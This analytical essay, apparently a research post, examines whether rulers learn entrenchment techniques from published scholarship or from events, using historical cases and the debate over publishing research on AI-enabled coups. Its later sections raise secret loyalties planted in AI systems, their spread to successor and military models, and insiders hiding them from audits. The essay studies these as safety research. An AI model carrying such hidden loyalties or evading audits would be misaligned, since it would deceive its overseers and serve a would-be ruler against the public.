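Hall's examples of copied laws come close to such a test. After Russia passed its foreign agents law in 2012, Azerbaijan, Tajikistan, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and China restricted non-governmental organisations between 2013 and 2017. Hall cites 2014 research by the political scientist Max Bader, who found that many post-Soviet states had copied Russian legislation without any direct transfer. Ukraine is the most telling case because by 2017 it had been fighting Russian-backed forces for three years, and its officials are unlikely to have asked Moscow for help with drafting. If they copied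 the Russian law, as Hall believes, they could have done so just by reading it.

Autocrats also adapt laws taken from democracies. One interviewee told Hall that Russia originally copied its electoral system from Germany, then kept altering it to make sure the authorities won. Foreign laws are easy to study because legislators publish them. Hall notes that regional organisations also collect their members' legislation, so one government can look up how Kazakhstan, for example, restricts the internet.

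A commander policing a crowd has to judge when to move, how many officers he needs and whether they will obey him, and he learns that better in an exercise or from someone who has done it than by reading. This would explain why Hall finds training and face-to-face talks among the security services, while laws seem to spread partly through reading. The interviewee and Hall may both be right, but about different techniques.

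The joke therefore gives only limited support to the claim that published analysis adds little. It implies that rulers' staff do use openly available material, and the copied laws show that a text can be enough when the measure is mainly text. But the staff copied a statute, not a scholar's account of how statutes keep rulers in power. An official who already has the Russian law may have no use for an article about it, unless the article explains which clauses caused the harm.

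Security institutions also publish some of their own analysis. Kazakov and Konovalov (2025), who work at a law institute of Russia's interior ministry, examined successful and failed colour revolutions in the former Soviet Union from 2003 to 2022. Their paper, *Цветные революции на постсоветском пространстве (2003–2022 гг.)*, appeared in an ordinary academic journal. In Belarus, a regional government website carried an official briefing, *Современные технологии дестабилизации общества* ("Modern technologies for destabilising society", 2021), the year after the mass protests of 2020. The briefing has many numbered slide cues, so it was evidently written to be read aloud to an audience. Such work spreads a regime's interpretation of events to people who had no part in forming it.

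Defeat may encourage such work. *Revolution and anti-revolution in the post-Soviet space*, an essay in the magazine Eurozine, argued that revolutionaries tend to stagnate intellectually once they hold power, while people around defeated regimes start thinking again. Its Belarusian author saw this in Russia after the Orange Revolution. Weyland found much the same among the reactionaries of 1848.

### The Chinese Communist Party and the Soviet collapse

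The most sustained example of a regime studying another's fall comes from China. Hall writes that the Chinese leadership responded to the Soviet collapse with a mixture of state-controlled markets, political reform and nationalism. This simplifies the history, since the market reforms began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union still looked secure. Deng Xiaoping revived them in early 1992, within weeks of its dissolution, and argued, without waiting for a research project, that economic progress was why the Party had survived the protests of 1989.

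The research went on for much longer. The American political scientist David Shambaugh described it in *China's Communist Party* (2008), drawing on interviews with officials and researchers, and on Chinese books and journals, some of them meant only for circulation inside the Party. Outsiders cannot consult the Party's central archives for these years, so he could establish what researchers argued more easily than what the leaders read.

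The researchers worked at several institutions, including the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and the Party department that handles relations with foreign parties. At first they blamed the Soviet collapse mainly on Mikhail Gorbachev's errors and on Western efforts to undermine communism by peaceful means. Later they gave more weight to problems that had built up over decades, such as a stagnant economy, rigid doctrine, a privileged official class and the cost of the arms race.

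Two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, with similar training, studied the Soviet collapse for years and reached different conclusions. Lu Nanquan, a specialist on the Soviet Union, traced it to the system that Stalin built and his successors failed to reform. Li Shenming, a vice-president of the Academy, blamed Soviet leaders from Nikita Khrushchev on for turning against Stalin and abandoning Marxism. A Chinese leader who believed Lu would want to loosen the political system, while one who believed Li would want to tighten discipline and protect the Party's official history.

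In 2006 Li's team turned his version into an eight-part film on the fall of the Soviet Communist Party to educate Party members, and Party organisations arranged for officials to watch it. Lu's work remained mostly in books and articles.

The research also influenced Party documents. In September 2004 the Central Committee, the Party's leading body between congresses, adopted a decision on strengthening the Party's capacity to govern. In it, the Committee warned that the Party could not take its hold on power for granted and told members to learn from the rise and fall of ruling parties elsewhere. Shambaugh connects the studies with practical measures, including more training for officials and the rebuilding of local Party branches. This is stronger evidence than Hall has for the KDB's dossier, because the Party said it was drawing lessons and the studies survive in print. It is still hard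 to say which measures the leaders would have taken anyway.

Xi Jinping gave his own answer in a speech in January 2013, soon after becoming Party leader. He said that the Soviet Party had repudiated its own history, including Lenin and Stalin, and had lost its leadership of the army. The Party's journal *Qiushi* published parts of the speech six years later. Xi's explanation is much closer to Li's than to Lu's. He may have taken it from Li's work or from a briefing, or he may have believed it already and found that some of the researchers agreed with him.

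The Soviet collapse alarmed the Chinese leadership and led its researchers to ask how a ruling communist party could lose power in a country it had controlled for seven decades. The answer was not plain from the event itself, since Li and Lu reached very different conclusions and the Party was still studying the collapse 13 years later. In cases like this one, rulers learn from both events and scholarship, because whoever explains an event has some influence over what the ruler learns from it.

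In both China and Belarus, that person was usually on the state's payroll. Regimes will often prefer a commissioned study to a foreign scholar's article because they can choose the question, keep the answer secret and reward analysts who reach a welcome conclusion. But the Chinese researchers also used Soviet archival documents that became available after 1991, and read Russian and Western historians of the Soviet Union. An outside author could therefore influence a leader who had never heard of him, through someone else's report, which no foreign researcher has seen.

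## When scholarship has reached rulers

The best evidence against the view that publications add little comes from a few cases in which there is a record of what rulers or their advisers read. But a ruler may read a book and ignore it, so the test in each case is what his government did next.

### Three ways to use research

In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, the American sociologist Carol Weiss (1979) listed seven things people may mean when they say policymakers used research. Later researchers usually work with three. Instrumental use means an official acts directly on a finding to solve a problem. Conceptual use means research changes how he sees a problem without settling any particular decision. Symbolic use means he cites research to justify a choice he made for other reasons.

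Weiss had earlier observed that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Carrie Conaway, who quotes that line and has spent her career connecting research with policy, thinks people in education expect instrumental use and overlook conceptual use, which she believes is far more common.

Each use could help a ruler stay in power. Instrumental use gives him a technique, conceptual use may alert him to a danger or correct his idea of its cause, and symbolic use helps him win over reluctant colleagues or foreign governments. But outsiders can detect instrumental use much more easily than conceptual use. The experimenters in Brazil could count which towns sent tax letters, which is not possible for changes in how a minister thinks about a problem because of something he read.

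### Huntington and the Brazilian generals

Samuel Huntington of Harvard, one of the best-known political scientists of his generation, argued in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) that whether a country was a democracy or a dictatorship mattered less than whether its government could govern. He also discussed Brazil, where the armed forces had seized power in 1964, and argued that officers in their position would resort to more and more repression, whatever they intended. By the early 1970s, Brazil's military leaders saw the same problem.

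Pereira (2021), in *Samuel P. Huntington, Brazilian 'Decompression' and Democracy*, used Huntington's personal papers to work out what he told Brazil's rulers. In October 1972 the Brazilian academic Cândido Mendes arranged for Huntington to meet José Leitão de Abreu, chief of staff to President Emílio Médici. Mendes wanted the regime to relax, and may have thought an outsider would be more convincing because officials in Brasília distrusted him. Leitão hoped to succeed Médici as a civilian president and thought a case for relaxation would help him. He asked Huntington how an authoritarian system could "decompress" and which country Brazil should copy.

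Huntington's answer circulated among officials in 1973, and in February 1974 he discussed it with General Golbery do Couto e Silva, the closest adviser of the incoming president, Ernesto Geisel. Huntington saw decompression as a way to make the regime more stable, and he did not recommend democracy. He advised the generals to settle first how the regime chose its presidents, then to bring powerful interest groups into politics, and only then to restore some civil and political rights. He also recommended a dominant party like the one that governed Mexico.

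The generals did nearly the reverse. They eased censorship in the mid-1970s, and on 1 January 1979 they revoked the decree that had let them detain opponents indefinitely. They changed the party system only after that, allowing several parties partly to split the opposition. Geisel recalled late in life that nothing came of Huntington's visits, and Golbery called the paper "pedestrian". Neither man had much reason to credit a foreigner, so the regime's actions are better evidence of his influence than their comments.

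Some historians disagree. Lemos (2014), in *The Harvard Connection and the Politics of Decompression*, writes that Huntington helped develop the strategy of gradual change. Pereira replies that any government in that position would have moved gradually and tried to keep control, so doing what Huntington advised on this point doesn't show that he influenced it. Lemos also points to a law on choosing the president that fitted Huntington's views, but the government issued it two months before he wrote his paper.

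Pereira's case is convincing, but it covers only instrumental use, because he measures influence by whether the government carried out the recommendations. He grants that Huntington gave the leaders some ideas to consider and helped to legitimise the decision to relax. In *Telegram 1850 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*, sent in March 1974, American diplomats similarly credited Huntington's visit with adding "decompression" to the local political vocabulary, though they found that the press had discussed it little.

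People can also learn from advice they reject. The political scientist Wanderley Guilherme dos Santos read Huntington's paper in 1973, disagreed with the idea of a dominant party and wrote his own paper, which put the restoration of rights first. The regime eventually followed the same order. Golbery knew what Huntington had recommended when he helped design the new party system, and this may have helped him see more clearly what he did not want.

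Huntington wrote the paper at the regime's request, so it was not published analysis. But he had already published a book on the difficulties officers face when they rule after a coup, which presumably helped persuade Leitão to ask him. A government can find a scholar through a published work even if no official learns anything from the text.

### Apartheid's borrowed strategies

Huntington's contact with South Africa was less direct. P.W. Botha became prime minister in 1978 and said he would reform apartheid. In September 1981 Huntington gave a lecture in Johannesburg on how a government like Botha's might do so. He argued that minority rule would become harder to maintain, and that a reformer had to fight conservatives and revolutionaries at once. He said reformers should act from a position of strength and would need "ambiguity, concealment, and deception" about their goals. They might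 also have to narrow political participation before broadening it. Two academic journals published the lecture in 1982, and a ruler could easily have read it as instructions.

Sazi Bongwe, a Harvard student, thinks Botha listened to Huntington. In the Mail & Guardian's *When PW Botha listened to the Harvard man* (2023), Bongwe points to the constitution Botha introduced in the mid-1980s. It created separate chambers of parliament for Indians and for people of mixed ancestry, whom apartheid law called Coloureds, and gave the black majority no seats. Huntington had suggested that the policy of assigning black South Africans to "homelands" might make it easier to give the two smaller groups some representation. Bongwe also quotes a 1987 article in *The Harvard Crimson*, according to which the constitutional proposals cited Huntington's lecture extensively.

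Gerrit Olivier, the political scientist who had invited Huntington, replied in the Mail & Guardian (*Harvard legend Samuel Huntington was not an apartheid advisor*, 2023) that Huntington had never advised Botha or dealt professionally with his ministers. Botha, according to his authorised biographer, thought Huntington's supposed influence was exaggerated if not imaginary.

The dates mostly support Olivier. Stemmet (2013), in *The Storms of Reforms*, calls Huntington one of the major influences on how Botha's government approached reform. But he also describes a twelve-point plan that Botha announced in September 1979, two years before the lecture. The plan already included a division of powers among white, Coloured and Indian South Africans, and separate states for black people. The CIA memorandum *South Africa* (1980), which used information only up to November 1980, also discussed reform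 under Botha. Botha's government therefore cannot have got the basic design from Huntington. If the *Crimson* article was right about the citations, officials used him symbolically, to give their plan academic respectability.

Olivier accepts that Botha's advisers must have read Huntington's published lecture, but argues that they did not follow it, because Huntington thought minority rule was doomed. They could still have used the tactics he described while ignoring that prediction. Researchers who argue that a regime will fail, but also describe how it might save itself, can't control which part officials use.

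Olivier also recalls a meeting with government representatives about an offer of free help from the Harvard negotiation expert Roger Fisher. They turned it down, and one of the government's main negotiators concluded, "We will do our own thing". Olivier says the government also ignored Arend Lijphart, a political scientist who favoured power-sharing. Both men were offering help with a settlement that would have taken away much of the government's power. A government that refuses such advice may still welcome advice on how to keep control.

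Stemmet reports that South African officers studied Mao Zedong, Che Guevara and Ho Chi Minh, as well as the wars in Algeria and Malaya. *The Rise of the South African Security Establishment* (Grundy, 1983) relays a journalist's report that South African strategists treated the work of Roger Trinquier, a French officer who had fought in Algeria, as "their bible". Trinquier argued that an army could control urban opposition with the right techniques. Grundy does not trace particular measures to Trinquier's books.

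The retired French general André Beaufre had a clearer influence. He argued that a state under revolutionary attack should coordinate its politics, economy, diplomacy and armed forces in a "total strategy" and use reforms to "cut the ground from under the feet of the malcontents". According to Defence-in-Depth's *Total National Strategy* (2017), his writings partly influenced South Africa's 1977 defence white paper, which described a Soviet-led "total onslaught" on the country. The government called its response the Total National Strategy, and combined reform with force much as he had advised. The similar wording is good evidence of copying, as it was with the post-Soviet laws.

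But Beaufre's readers also had experience of their own. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which investigated abuses under apartheid, traced the career of General Magnus Malan, who became defence minister in 1980. He first encountered theories of counter-insurgency on an American staff course in 1962–63, and then commanded troops in what is now Namibia. As head of the army from 1973 to 1976, he saw joint committees set up to run the war there, and these became the model for the national security system that Botha's government announced in 1979. According to the TRC, Botha called a key planning conference that year largely because leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, had visited Vietnam to learn from the general who had defeated France there. Beaufre seems to have supplied a name and a theory for methods that officers were partly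 developing in the field, which is conceptual use with some symbolic use.

The clearest instrumental use of a text in South Africa was of *Lessons Drawn from Past Revolutionary Wars*, which C.A. Fraser wrote in the late 1960s while chief of the army. On 18 July 1985, with the black townships in revolt, the State Security Council adopted eleven principles for countering revolution that the TRC found were closely based on Fraser's text. Much of the book later circulated among officials with a foreword by Botha. The TRC presents the text's adoption as one sign of a shift towards counter-revolutionary warfare, in which the security forces came to carry out covert killings, arson and sabotage. By the end of 1987 the government had regained control, though many other measures contributed, including a national state of emergency.

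Fraser's text shows that rulers can take a technique from a written analysis of other people's wars, though it is an internal study and so doesn't directly refute the claim that publications add little. The text had been available for more than 15 years when the council adopted its principles. A researcher looking in 1975 for its effects on the government's domestic policy might have found few.

### Tocqueville and Schmitt in China

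Alexis de Tocqueville's influence in China is much less concrete. His 1856 study of the causes of the French Revolution, *The Old Regime and the Revolution*, is well known for arguing that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform. Around 2012 Wang Qishan, who that November became one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders and head of its discipline watchdog, was urging people to read it.

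The economist Hua Sheng, who used to work under Wang, spread the news in a post about visiting his "old leader", who recommended the book. According to the post, which the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith quotes in an article for the Hoover Institution, the leader believed that China would not modernise smoothly and that its people had not yet paid enough of a price. The book sold out in many Beijing shops. By March 2013, the bookshop at the Central Party School was advertising it at the entrance as recommended by Wang Qishan (China Daily 2013).

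Wang had trained as a historian and may have been interested in the book for a long time. According to hearsay reported in *Tocqueville and China's political predicament* (He, 2013), he had been recommending it to officials some years earlier. The journalist Ching Cheong, in *Why China frets about revolution* (2013), dates Wang's urging to early 2012, when he says the leadership was shaken by the fall of Bo Xilai, a regional Party leader said to have been planning a coup. Both accounts could be true if the crisis gave Wang a reason to press a book he already admired.

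Readers disagreed about what the book taught. Caixin's *Tocqueville in China* (2012) observed that conservatives liked its emphasis on order and its suspicion of crowds, while liberals liked its ideas about equality and civil society. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Why Are the Architects of China's Anticorruption Campaign (Mis-)Reading Tocqueville?* notes that Wang's advice came just as the Party's anticorruption drive was beginning. But Party leaders had treated corruption as a threat to their rule for years, and no account shows Wang taking a particular measure from Tocqueville. Wang most plausibly used the book conceptually, to think about the risks of reform.

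Many officials instead read it to learn what their leaders were thinking. Cary Huang's *Tocqueville's advice on French revolution captures Chinese leaders' attention*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that a civil servant in a Beijing bookshop told him he wanted to know what Wang was thinking. Global Voices' *Tocqueville French Revolution Classic on China's Bestsellers List* (2012) reports that the historian Chong Ming made the same point about civil servants generally. A leader's recommendation can therefore get thousands of officials to read a foreign book, but their reading it doesn't show that any of them used its argument.

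The ideas of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, reached China mainly through professors. Schmitt argued that the sovereign is whoever decides when to suspend the normal legal order, and that politics depends on telling friends from enemies. Chinese translations of his books multiplied from the early 2000s, many of them thanks to the philosopher Liu Xiaofeng. Two law professors at Peking University, Jiang Shigong and Chen Duanhong, drew on his ideas to argue that the state's survival comes before particular constitutional rules.

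These professors were closer to power than most foreign scholars get. Jiang worked for several years at Beijing's liaison office in Hong Kong and is widely reported to have helped write the 2014 white paper in which the central government claimed comprehensive jurisdiction over the city. In 2018 Chen drew on Schmitt to argue for putting national security ahead of civil rights there. Two years later Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong.

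The mass protests of 2019 explain the timing of that law much better than Schmitt's writings do. Beijing had wanted security legislation in Hong Kong since at least 2003, when the local government dropped a bill after a huge march. The Party also already knew how to suspend rights, having imposed martial law in Beijing in 1989. Schmitt's most likely contribution was symbolic, since he gave lawyers a way to present the leadership's will as a constitutional principle. That could matter to a government that wants judges and civil servants to cooperate willingly.

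### Lectures, a Go match and American reports

Chinese leaders also hear from scholars about AI. The Politburo, made up of the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, holds regular study sessions at which an expert lectures and the general secretary then speaks. On 31 October 2018, Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture, and Xi called for wider use of AI in public services and in governing society. On 25 April 2025, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured, and Xi stressed self-reliance in the technology and called for systems to warn of its risks and respond to emergencies.

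These sessions show that academics can reach the top of an autocracy, but they are much weaker evidence that academics influence its decisions. State media reported Xi's remarks at length and said little about the lectures. Officials choose the topic and the speaker, and Xi's staff presumably prepare his remarks in advance. The 2018 session took place more than a year after China published its national AI plan, so it cannot have inspired the plan. It probably served in part to tell lower officials that the leadership considered AI important. Still, a professor preparing such a lecture reads the international literature and decides what to mention, so an idea published in English could reach Xi this way without its author's name.

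The plan itself is a better test of whether events or publications influence rulers more. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it on 20 July 2017 with the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The plan also described AI as a means of maintaining social stability, by sensing and predicting changes in what groups of people think. One common explanation for the plan is AlphaGo, a program built by Google-owned DeepMind that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and the Chinese world number one, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Others point to AI reports the White House published in October 2016, including a national research strategy.

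Testimony supports the AlphaGo explanation. In July 2017 the *New York Times* reported that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI thought Lee's defeat had deeply impressed politicians. Go originated in China, and people could understand a machine's victory without a technical explanation. However, the match contained no policy ideas, and Ke Jie's defeat came only two months before the plan appeared, when most of the drafting must have been finished.

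The case for the American reports rests more on documents. The plan notes in its opening pages that the major developed countries were treating AI as a national strategy and issuing plans for it, and the United States was the most prominent of those countries. But a government document is more likely to cite foreign strategies than a board game, and rivalry with the United States was an acceptable justification for spending, whatever the drafters really thought.

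Both explanations leave out the plan's technical content, which came largely from Chinese engineers. In a 2016 paper Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, set out a programme he called AI 2.0, organised around areas such as big data, crowd intelligence and the combination of human and machine intelligence. The plan's research priorities closely match these areas. The academy had reportedly begun this work before AlphaGo played Lee. AlphaGo probably made leaders more willing to act, and the American reports gave them a comparison and an argument. Chinese engineers already had proposals ready, much as Fraser's text had been ready for the State Security Council.

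The AlphaGo case also makes it unusually easy to distinguish the effect of publicity from the effect of a published method. In January 2016, DeepMind described how the program worked in a paper in *Nature*, which specialists read. Politicians noticed the match with Lee, which took place about six weeks later. By March 2017 the Chinese company Tencent had a Go program strong enough to win an international computer tournament. The match had given companies a reason to build such a program, and the published method made it much easier to do.

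### A vice-president and a scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. It follows an imaginary American company month by month as its AI systems take over AI research and the United States races China. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down and regain control, and a small committee of officials and executives ends up in charge of AI far more capable than any human.

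The following month US Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

Few publications have such good evidence of reaching someone so senior so quickly, but the evidence that *AI 2027* had any effect is much weaker. Vance had worried about Chinese competition before it appeared, and the administration's AI policy went on emphasising speed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted to warn readers against a race, but Vance's answer focused on the reason for racing. He may have found support in *AI 2027* for something he already believed, as Botha's advisers may have done with Huntington, if they read him. He may also have thought about AI differently afterwards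 in ways that no policy document records.

*AI 2027* probably benefited from being written as a story. In the persuasion experiments, people gave more weight to single stories than to statistics when they felt personally threatened, and *AI 2027* puts its forecasts into scenes in which a president has to choose. The story blurs the distinction between an event and an analysis by letting readers experience something that hasn't happened. Vance does not lead an autocracy, but fears about AI-enabled entrenchment also concern elected politicians, and a story about a small group gaining control of AI is close to what worries researchers.

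### What these cases share, and whether they are typical

| What reached the ruler | Who brought it | Problem already felt | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington's paper, Brazil | Mendes, an academic with access | Repression was hard to wind down | Symbolic, perhaps conceptual |
| Huntington's lecture, South Africa | Unclear | Apartheid needed reform to survive | Symbolic, if any |
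| Beaufre's books | Army officers | Guerrilla wars in the region | Conceptual and symbolic |
| Fraser's study | The army | The township revolt | Instrumental |
| Tocqueville's history | Wang himself | Reform might set off a crisis | Conceptual for Wang |
| Schmitt's theory | Chinese law professors | Resistance in Hong Kong | Symbolic |
| American AI reports | Chinese advisers and drafters | Falling behind the United States | Conceptual and symbolic |
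| *AI 2027* | Unclear | Rivalry with China | None shown beyond reading |

In every case the government was already concerned with a problem to which the work seemed relevant, which limits what a publication can do. This limit offers little comfort about entrenchment, because every ruler has the problem of keeping power.

Most of the works also depended on someone the ruler or his staff trusted. Mendes could get Huntington into a meeting that Mendes might not have got on his own. Fraser had been head of the army. The Brazilian mayors heard about tax letters from an organisation that worked for them. A vivid story, like those in Tocqueville and *AI 2027*, is less essential. The texts that governments used most directly were Beaufre's strategic theory and Fraser's principles.

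There are too few cases to say how often any of this happens, and they came to light for unusual reasons. Researchers can follow Huntington's advice to Brazil because Harvard's archives hold his papers. The TRC could read about Fraser's study because it was investigating the old government after apartheid ended. Wang wanted people to hear his recommendation, and Vance is an elected politician who gives long interviews. None of these conditions holds for the security service of an autocracy that is still in power.

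The known cases could understate scholarship's influence, because the most direct use of a text turned up in a government whose records investigators later opened. They might find similar documents in other countries if they could look. But fame can also exaggerate influence. Huntington told Mendes in 2002 that he had warm memories of their work to help Brazil towards democracy. Admirers repeated the story, as did critics who thought he had been serving American capitalism, but the archives mostly show that he had less influence than the story suggested.

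The shortage of known cases is strong evidence that rulers rarely use published analysis only if such use would usually become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain government has used a certain book. If such use would become public one time in 20, finding no trace should lower that estimate only to about 49%. If it would become public four times in five, finding no trace should lower the estimate to about 17%. The Brazilian case is closer to the second situation, because Pereira had Huntington's papers and could compare the advice with the regime's actions. The first is more realistic for most autocracies.

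Scholarship that reaches rulers rarely leaves a trace. Someone who summarises an article for a minister may leave out the author, and an official in a government that blames foreign plots for its troubles has good reason not to cite a foreign scholar. When an article only changes how someone thinks, it may leave no record, since the reader may forget where the idea came from. Few historians look for such traces, since they would first have to guess which article a ruler's staff had read.

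## What this implies for publishing research on AI-enabled entrenchment

Researchers who study AI-enabled entrenchment have to decide what to publish without knowing who will read it or what those readers will do. Past cases can't settle what to publish, because so few left a record. But researchers can ask who would learn something new from a text, how soon they would have learned it from events anyway, and who else would benefit from knowing it.

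### The argument that research could backfire

Some of the people who do this research raised the worry themselves. In her guide for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar wrote that work against concentrated power could make things worse in three ways. It could provoke opposition to safeguards from people who expect to gain from such power, give power-seekers ideas, or set off a scramble in which people try to seize power first because they believe their rivals are about to. The view that rulers learn from events addresses only the worry about ideas, since a scramble requires no new technique.

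Hadshar recommended less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". She also advised researchers to prefer work that would be hard for a power-seeker to misuse. Such a person could do little with rules that make AI companies disclose more, or with audits that test AI systems for hidden goals, but could do more with detailed threat modelling, which means working out how a seizure of power could happen in order to prevent it. She thought people who doubt their judgement on these questions, or have nobody with good judgement to advise them, should work on something else.

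She was more specific in a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, where her crude example of what not to publish was a detailed, novel handbook for staging a coup with AI. She favours keeping public work abstract, and thinks authors should ask what each kind of reader already knows. Because she has no technical background, she doubts she would think of a clever technical route that the head of an AI company had missed, but she might notice something that had not occurred to the head of state of a country with little AI. Her own guide was originally about AI-enabled coups, and she changed the subject partly because people were less likely to fight over a duller title.

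The experiments suggest that vivid messages persuade people somewhat more than dull ones. If so, a dull paper will also do less to alert the people who could stop a coup.

### The argument for more detail

Davidson, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Finnveden and Hadshar, wants more threat modelling. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he listed questions he thinks deserve closer study. How hard would it be to give an AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing? Could that system pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to military systems? When a government buys automated weapons, who has the legal authority to decide whom they obey?

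He expects such work to suggest safeguards. In his example, AI companies deposit copies of their models with a trusted outside body, so that a plotter cannot destroy the evidence and inspectors can test the copies years later with better tools. This is a fair answer to Hadshar's preference for safeguards, because people designing a safeguard need to know what it has to withstand.

The two are closer than they appear, because researchers can do detailed work without publishing all of it, and Davidson also dislikes alarming language in public. He told AXRP that explicit talk of coups helps people think clearly, but that in many settings it sounds extreme and seems to accuse individuals. He prefers "system integrity", which means that a system does what its makers claim and nobody has tampered with it. In an earlier interview for 80,000 Hours, he said that raising awareness of the issue is not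 "unambiguously good", because it could become polarised. He pointed out that people can argue for transparency on many grounds without mentioning the risk that one person seizes absolute power.

That approach could weaken the safeguards it is meant to secure. A legislator who has heard only that transparency is good practice may trade it away because he does not know what it protects against.

Forethought gives two reasons for acting early that are also reasons to publish. First, governments and companies need safeguards in place by the time AI can give real help with a coup, and contracts, laws and technical tests take time to develop. Second, nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have reason to agree on protections against whoever it turns out to be. Philosophers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Leaders can hardly agree to guard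 against a danger they have never heard of, so circulating the research privately among a few researchers would not be enough.

Once one company or government has a clear lead in AI, its leaders will know that they would probably benefit from weak safeguards. If this argument for publishing is sound, it is strongest now, while it is less clear who would benefit.

### Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

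The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper that classified the ways true information can do harm. Detailed data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea can be dangerous even without the details. Drawing attention to facts that are already available can also do harm. An author who points out that everything in a paper was already public has addressed the first two dangers but not the third. The events claim is a better response to the third, since the death of a dictator draws far more attention than an article.

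*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a way to weigh harm against benefit when publishing AI research, which Bostrom's categories do not provide. Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating program, because it feared misuse. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish a flaw in a program after giving its maker time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments apply to AI.

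In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe ask two questions about potential attackers. The first is whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves, hearing it from each other or reading someone else's publication. The second is whether they would read the work, understand it and have everything else they need to use it. The people who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

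The same questions apply to defenders, and it also matters how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

The reply that rulers learn from dramatic events amounts to claiming that they would have got the knowledge anyway, by a route that Shevlane and Dafoe do not list. Two of their warnings apply to it. They argue that researchers should not excuse a publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. People who make the reply tend to do this when they use Putin as their example, because he has large security services to study revolutions for him, while a colonel in a small country does not.

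Publishing software flaws favours defenders because the maker wants to fix them, can often do so within weeks and can send the fix to every user. Publishing nuclear engineering research favours attackers because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Research on AI-enabled entrenchment falls somewhere between these cases. Only a few organisations build the most advanced AI, so rules that bind them and the governments that buy from them would cover much of the danger. But Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and they are the people who would have to adopt the rules.

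Research on safeguards can help attackers too. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that researchers built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When its detector filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect. Audits for secret loyalties could have the same problem. Davidson wants researchers to study how much better an insider could hide a loyalty if he knew how the company would test for it.

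The advice to prefer safeguards over threat modelling needs a qualification. A company can safely announce that it runs audits, but a full description of the tests may help someone pass them. Yet if the tests stay secret, outsiders cannot judge whether they are any good, and the head of the company may know them anyway.

### A simple model of what a paper adds

Suppose events that would teach a ruler a certain lesson happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that none happens in T years is e^(−λT). Suppose also that a paper containing the same lesson reaches him at the start of that period with probability r. The chance that after T years he knows the lesson only because of the paper is then r·e^(−λT).

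These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. Let r be 0.1 and T be ten years. If an instructive event happens every five years on average (λ = 0.2), the paper adds a chance of about 0.014, or one in 70. If one happens every 50 years (λ = 0.02), the paper adds about 0.082, or one in 12.

How often rulers can learn a lesson from other rulers' falls depends on the lesson. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, or about four a year. At that rate, a paper that merely explains that armies can overthrow presidents adds practically nothing to what rulers learn from events. No AI-controlled army has staged a coup, so a ruler might wait a very long time for one to learn from.

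The formula leaves out how much sooner a ruler learns the lesson. If the paper reaches him on the first day of the ten years, he spends an average of 4.3 of those years knowing something that events would not yet have taught him when λ is 0.2, and 9.1 years when λ is 0.02. Measured this way, the paper contributes about half as much when events are frequent as when they are rare, compared with a sixth as much under the formula. A head start of a few years may be enough for someone who wants to install a secret loyalty before the auditors arrive.

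The formula also assumes that events do not affect the paper's chance of reaching the ruler. Fraser's study suggests that they do, since the South African government adopted the study's principles only once a revolt was under way. Suppose an event gives the ruler only a motive, and his staff then look for a technique and find it in the paper with probability r. The paper then adds r times the chance that an event happens, so it is more useful to him when events are frequent.

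| Illustrative result over ten years | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ruler knows the lesson only because of the paper | 0.014 | 0.082 |
| Average head start for a ruler whom the paper reaches | 4.3 years | 9.1 years |
| Chance that an event leads his staff to the paper | 0.086 | 0.018 |

The historical cases in which events gave rulers a motive but the technique came from elsewhere look more like the last row than the first. The reply to the worried researchers is therefore sound for lessons that rulers can learn fully from an event, but it could be backwards for techniques that they can't learn that way.

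Even where the first row applies, it does not show that publishing is good, because legislators, judges and employees of AI companies see the same news as rulers. If the paper reaches them with probability d, it adds d·e^(−λT) to what they know. Both sides' gains shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at d to r however often events happen. Someone who believes that rulers learned everything in a paper from Qaddafi's death should also believe that their opponents did. In that case the paper would do little harm, but there would also be little reason to write it.

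### If the first event is irreversible

An event can help autocrats more than defenders if it happens too late for defenders to use what they learn from it. If a president replaced his army with machines that obeyed only him, his citizens would learn how it could happen only when they could no longer do much about it, so they would need a warning beforehand. Rulers elsewhere could still copy him.

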